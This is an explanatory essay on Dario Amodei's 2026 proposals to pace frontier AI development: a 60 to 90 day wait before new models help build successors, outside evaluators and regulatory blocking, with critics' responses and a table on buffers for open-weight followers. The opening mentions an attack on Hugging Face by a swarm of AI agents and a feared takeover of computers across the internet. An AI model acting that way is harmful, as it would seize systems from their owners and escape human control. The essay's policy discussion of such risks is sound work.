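Amodei (2026) made a milder proposal in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that the companies building the most advanced models should improve them more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

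He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are capable enough for that. He believes the risk could fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers even a year or two more and they used it to make models behave as intended.

The September plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that letting others watch isn't the same as slowing down. The second step would need the American government to waive its competition rules so that rival companies could discuss limits.

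On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five rules for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them, and they would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
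- Outside evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
- A much more capable model may not help improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency can extend the wait.
- Regulators block models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. Amodei doesn't yet say what the levels should be.

Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which partly addresses Infobae's complaint. It is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period.

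The waiting period is mainly a precaution against losing control of AI, since it gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. It is fairly ordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's tests. It acts before a harm occurs, but Congress would have to pass it, and it restricts the companies whose systems might do the damage.

Several critics think Anthropic's delays do far too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, while its six-week training delay would gain only two or three days. These estimates are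 very uncertain. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

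Others doubt that the rules would bind anyone. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the training would otherwise have started, and that the company decides when the delay ends. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the rules but thinks companies could game the risk reports. He also says evaluators haven't been given the full access they were promised, because companies want to protect their secrets. These are good arguments for preferring a law with real penalties to voluntary promises.

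In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who could block a model, and that rules written for rich companies keep out their rivals. The exemption for smaller companies partly answers the second objection, at least until one of them develops a frontier model. The first is harder to answer. Amodei wants a well-defined process for blocking models, but Lifland expects disputed judgement calls anyway, because nobody can yet measure the models' risks well.

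Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's call for regulation was poorly received outside Anthropic. But Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

The effect of slowing the frontier on misuse depends on the companies that follow. Suppose open-weight developers are six months behind the leader, and the leader needs six more months to reach a dangerous capability.

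| | Leader reaches it | Followers release it | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Only the leader loses two months | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Both lose two months | Month 8 | Month 14 | 6 months |
| Everyone works at half speed | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |

If only the leader slows down, attackers with open-weight models get the capability on the same day as before, so defenders have a shorter buffer in which to prepare. If the leader and the followers both lose two months, the buffer stays the same, but people who are already preparing gain two months. The buffer gets longer only if the followers lose more time than the leader, as they do when everyone works at half speed.

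Followers learn from leaders' models, so slowing the leaders would probably slow the followers somewhat. But a law for American companies wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from using a released American model in its own research during the 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. President Trump has cited the risk that China catches up to argue for milder rules.

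Amodei proposes slowing the followers as well. Infocom, a Greek technology magazine, reports that he repeats his July call for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and also wants to end Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. If this worked, it would lengthen the buffer and let American companies take more care, but also leave more power with them and their government.

Lifland doubts that the lead can ever be long enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause its AI research and development first, to gain time and show that it is serious, and resume development slowly if China refused. In September the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which falls far short of a shared limit on the speed of development.
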